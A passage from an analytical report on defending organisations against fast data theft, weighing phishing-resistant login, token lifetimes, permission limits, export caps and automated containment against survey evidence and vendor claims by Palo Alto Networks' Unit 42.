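**Phishing-resistant login** uses a passkey or a hardware key that works only with the genuine website. Ordinary multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a code or a tap on a phone as well as a password, is weaker because a fake page can pass the login to the real site and keep the resulting session token. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that Unit 42 lists this weakness among the identity problems it sees in its investigations. Sophos found that MFA was missing altogether in 59% of its cases. Neither kind of login helps if a caller persuades the help desk to register a new key, so staff have to verify such requests through a separate channel.

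**Short-lived tokens** offer limited protection against fast thefts. A token that expires after eight hours won't stop a thief who uses it at once and finishes within the hour. Shorter lifetimes mainly help when criminals collect tokens to use or sell later. Unit 42 also recommends checking the device, location and risk throughout a session, which could block a stolen token the first time someone uses it from an unfamiliar machine.

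**Fewer standing permissions** means administrators request temporary extra rights, with approval, instead of always having them. An intruder who steals an administrator's account has to request the rights too, which takes time and gives the team a request to notice. Unit 42 found that some of the excessive permissions in cloud accounts had gone unused for 60 days or more, so a company could probably remove many of them without disrupting anyone's work.

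**Limits on bulk export** are the only measure here that slows the copying itself. Suppose a database holds a million customer records and a connected application may read at most 10,000 an hour. A thief with that application's token would need 100 hours to copy everything and would get about 12,000 records, or about 1%, in 72 minutes. That is still a breach, and Unit 42 might still record a very short time to exfiltration. Unit 42 recommends tighter control over how data moves but doesn't suggest specific limits.

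The victim of the Drift token theft learned only afterwards how many other applications had access. An inventory of connected applications would have helped. Unit 42 advises companies to give each connection an owner, remove dormant ones and plan in advance how to revoke tokens if a supplier is compromised. Without such a plan, a team spends the first hour after a supplier's warning finding out whether it uses the product.

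The 90% finding supports these measures, but it doesn't mean they would have prevented 90% of breaches. Investigators look for gaps after a break-in, and nearly every organisation has some, breached or not. Excessive permissions in cloud accounts, for example, exist at almost any company. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many intruders would have failed if the victim had closed the gap, or rank the gaps by how often they mattered.

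The finding also covers breaches of every speed. But if it holds for the thefts that Unit 42 timed, fewer than 10% of them had no preventable gap. Even if all of those thefts were among the 22% that took under an hour, more than half of the under-an-hour thefts (at least 12 of the 22 percentage points) would still have had a preventable gap.

### Containment without a person

Automatic containment removes the waits for an analyst and for approval. In the worked example, a rule that ends a suspicious session within two minutes of the alert would cut the total from 325 minutes to 22. There is no published figure for the share of thefts this would stop, but it would be at least 78%.

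*Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (a cyber intelligence agency) and its partners, describes the usual tools. A SIEM platform collects and analyses logs, and a SOAR platform carries out preset responses, known as playbooks. The agency's examples of automatic responses include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials.

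Whether such an action should run without a person depends largely on the cost of a false alarm.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Run automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions and require a new login | A few minutes of one person's time | Yes |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | One person can't work until someone releases it | Usually |
| Revoke a connected application's token | Data stop flowing between two services | Yes, if the application's owner has agreed |
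| Disable an administrator's account | The people needed for the response may lose access | Only if they have a tested emergency account |
| Isolate a server that customers depend on | Sales or services stop | Rarely |

A short calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the share of alerts that are real, B the loss the company avoids by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Automation pays if

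p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose one alert in 200 is real. If wrongly ending a session costs $15 of an employee's time, automation pays once B exceeds about $3,000, which is a small amount for a data theft. If wrongly isolating the ordering system costs $20,000, B has to exceed almost $4 million, but that threshold would fall to $20,000 if half the alerts were real. Detection rules that produce fewer false alerts therefore make more actions safe to automate.

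Many teams are far from that accuracy. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform can misclassify normal behaviour as an attack and disrupt services. The agency considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team and an established SIEM.

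Automation can also miss attacks, which is a less visible failure. The agency gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers. An intruder on one of the other two might never trigger a playbook, and a team that relies on automation may have stopped checking for intrusions itself. Automation may also contain only part of an intrusion, for instance by disabling an account while the intruder still holds a token for a connected application. An intruder who works out what triggers a lockout could set it off deliberately to keep administrators out.

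A cautious team can start by running a new rule for a month in a mode that only logs the actions it would have taken. The team can then count the false alarms and use that number in the calculation above. Next, it can switch on the least disruptive actions for a small group of users and practise reversing them. The most informative test is a simulated theft from a test account, preferably at night, timed from the first login until every session and token has stopped working. The team should repeat the test after major changes to its systems, since a playbook may depend on an account or server that no longer exists.

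People can still follow a fixed plan for the remaining decisions. Sean Malone, security chief at the access-control company BeyondTrust, recommends rehearsing and automating the "first 30 minutes": revoking sessions, changing keys and passwords, isolating the most valuable systems and cutting outbound connections (Sivesind, 2026, *The Machine-Speed Mandate*). If the 30 minutes start with the alert, the example team would finish 50 minutes after the break-in.

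### Response times with and without automation

There is little good evidence on how much time automation saves in practice. Lemon's survey of roughly 300 respondents is the most useful, though its sponsor, Rapid7, sells detection and response products. Lemon asked how long teams typically take to contain a threat after first detecting it.

| Typical time from detection to containment | 2024 | 2025 |
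|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Minutes | 41% | 40% |
| Hours | 33% | 38% |
| Within a day | 8% | 8% |
| Several days | 5% | 5% |
| Unknown | 5% | 6% |

About half the teams took hours or longer to respond in 2025, not counting the time the intruder went undetected. Most of those teams would therefore be too late to stop the fastest quarter of thefts. The response times are also people's own estimates of a typical case, so they may be shorter than the actual times.

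In the same survey, 13% of teams had fully integrated automatic response, down from 16%, and 66% had partially integrated it. Lemon doesn't compare the response times of teams with and without automation. But only 3% of all teams respond within seconds, so at least three quarters of those with full automation take longer, assuming the same people answered both questions. They may automate only the containment step and still wait for a person to confirm the threat. Lemon thinks response slowed because incidents have become more complex and teams have to check them more carefully before acting.

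Evidence on AI has similar gaps. Crowley found that 79% of security operations centres use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. He worries most about analysts who trust AI output they can't check. That risk grows if the output directly triggers containment. In Kohgadai's survey, 46% of the teams that had built their own AI tools had since scrapped or replaced them. Unit 42 writes that organisations with well-managed identities contained attacks faster, but gives no times.

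A fair test would randomly assign similar alerts to automatic or manual containment, then compare the number of false alarms and the time until the intruder lost access. A large monitoring service could run it with actions that cause little disruption, such as ending sessions.

### Which advice depends on AI

Much of Unit 42's advice matches something in Palo Alto Networks' catalogue, and a buyer should ask for more evidence where the two coincide.

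| Unit 42's advice | Does the company sell it? | Does it depend on AI having sped up thefts? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login and temporary administrator rights | Partly; many other suppliers offer both | No |
| Removing unused application connections | Partly; a team can start with its existing admin settings | No |
| Automatic patching of critical flaws in internet-facing systems | Partly; it sells tools that find exposed systems | No |
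| Bringing logs together from all important systems | Yes | No |
| A single platform for network and cloud security | Yes | No |
| A secure browser for company work | Yes | No |
| A standing contract with incident responders | Yes, through Unit 42 | No |
| AI agents that investigate and contain attacks | Yes | Partly |
| Alerts on suspicious questions to internal AI assistants | Yes | No, but it matters only if intruders use the assistants |

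The advice to buy a single platform has the weakest support. In the report it is one recommendation among many, but Palo Alto Networks made a "unified platform approach" the heading for all of them in its press release. The argument for it is reasonable, since many organisations run 50 or more security products and analysts lose time moving between them. But a company can also connect its existing tools or retire some of them, and Unit 42 doesn't compare response times between customers with one platform and customers with several. Relying on one supplier also has risks. Both flaws that Unit 42 corrected for in its case data were in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software.

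Unit 42 tells defenders to take in "all relevant security data", but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that teams tend to collect too much, which causes false alarms and makes them miss real attacks. The two positions are compatible if "relevant" excludes a lot of data.

The recommendation most closely tied to the claim about AI is Unit 42's statement that defenders must deploy AI agents to keep pace. In a Unit 42 interview, Richard Emerson likewise argues that organisations have to fight AI with AI. But an ordinary script can revoke a stolen token in seconds, whether a person or an AI stole it. A model could help more with triage, where someone has to make sense of evidence from many systems. In the same interview, Andy Piazza instead thinks existing controls can deal with AI-assisted attacks, and that companies should emphasise prevention because teams that mainly detect and respond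 may not keep up.

Sophos is sceptical about AI but recommends much the same basics: phishing-resistant MFA, quick patching, round-the-clock monitoring (a service it sells) and longer log retention.

The cause of the speed-up still affects what a company should do first. If stolen application tokens explain most of it, the company should start with its connected applications and export limits. If AI agents explain most of it, thefts from ordinary networks will probably get faster too, and the company has more reason to automate containment on those networks and to plan for thefts that take less than 72 minutes.
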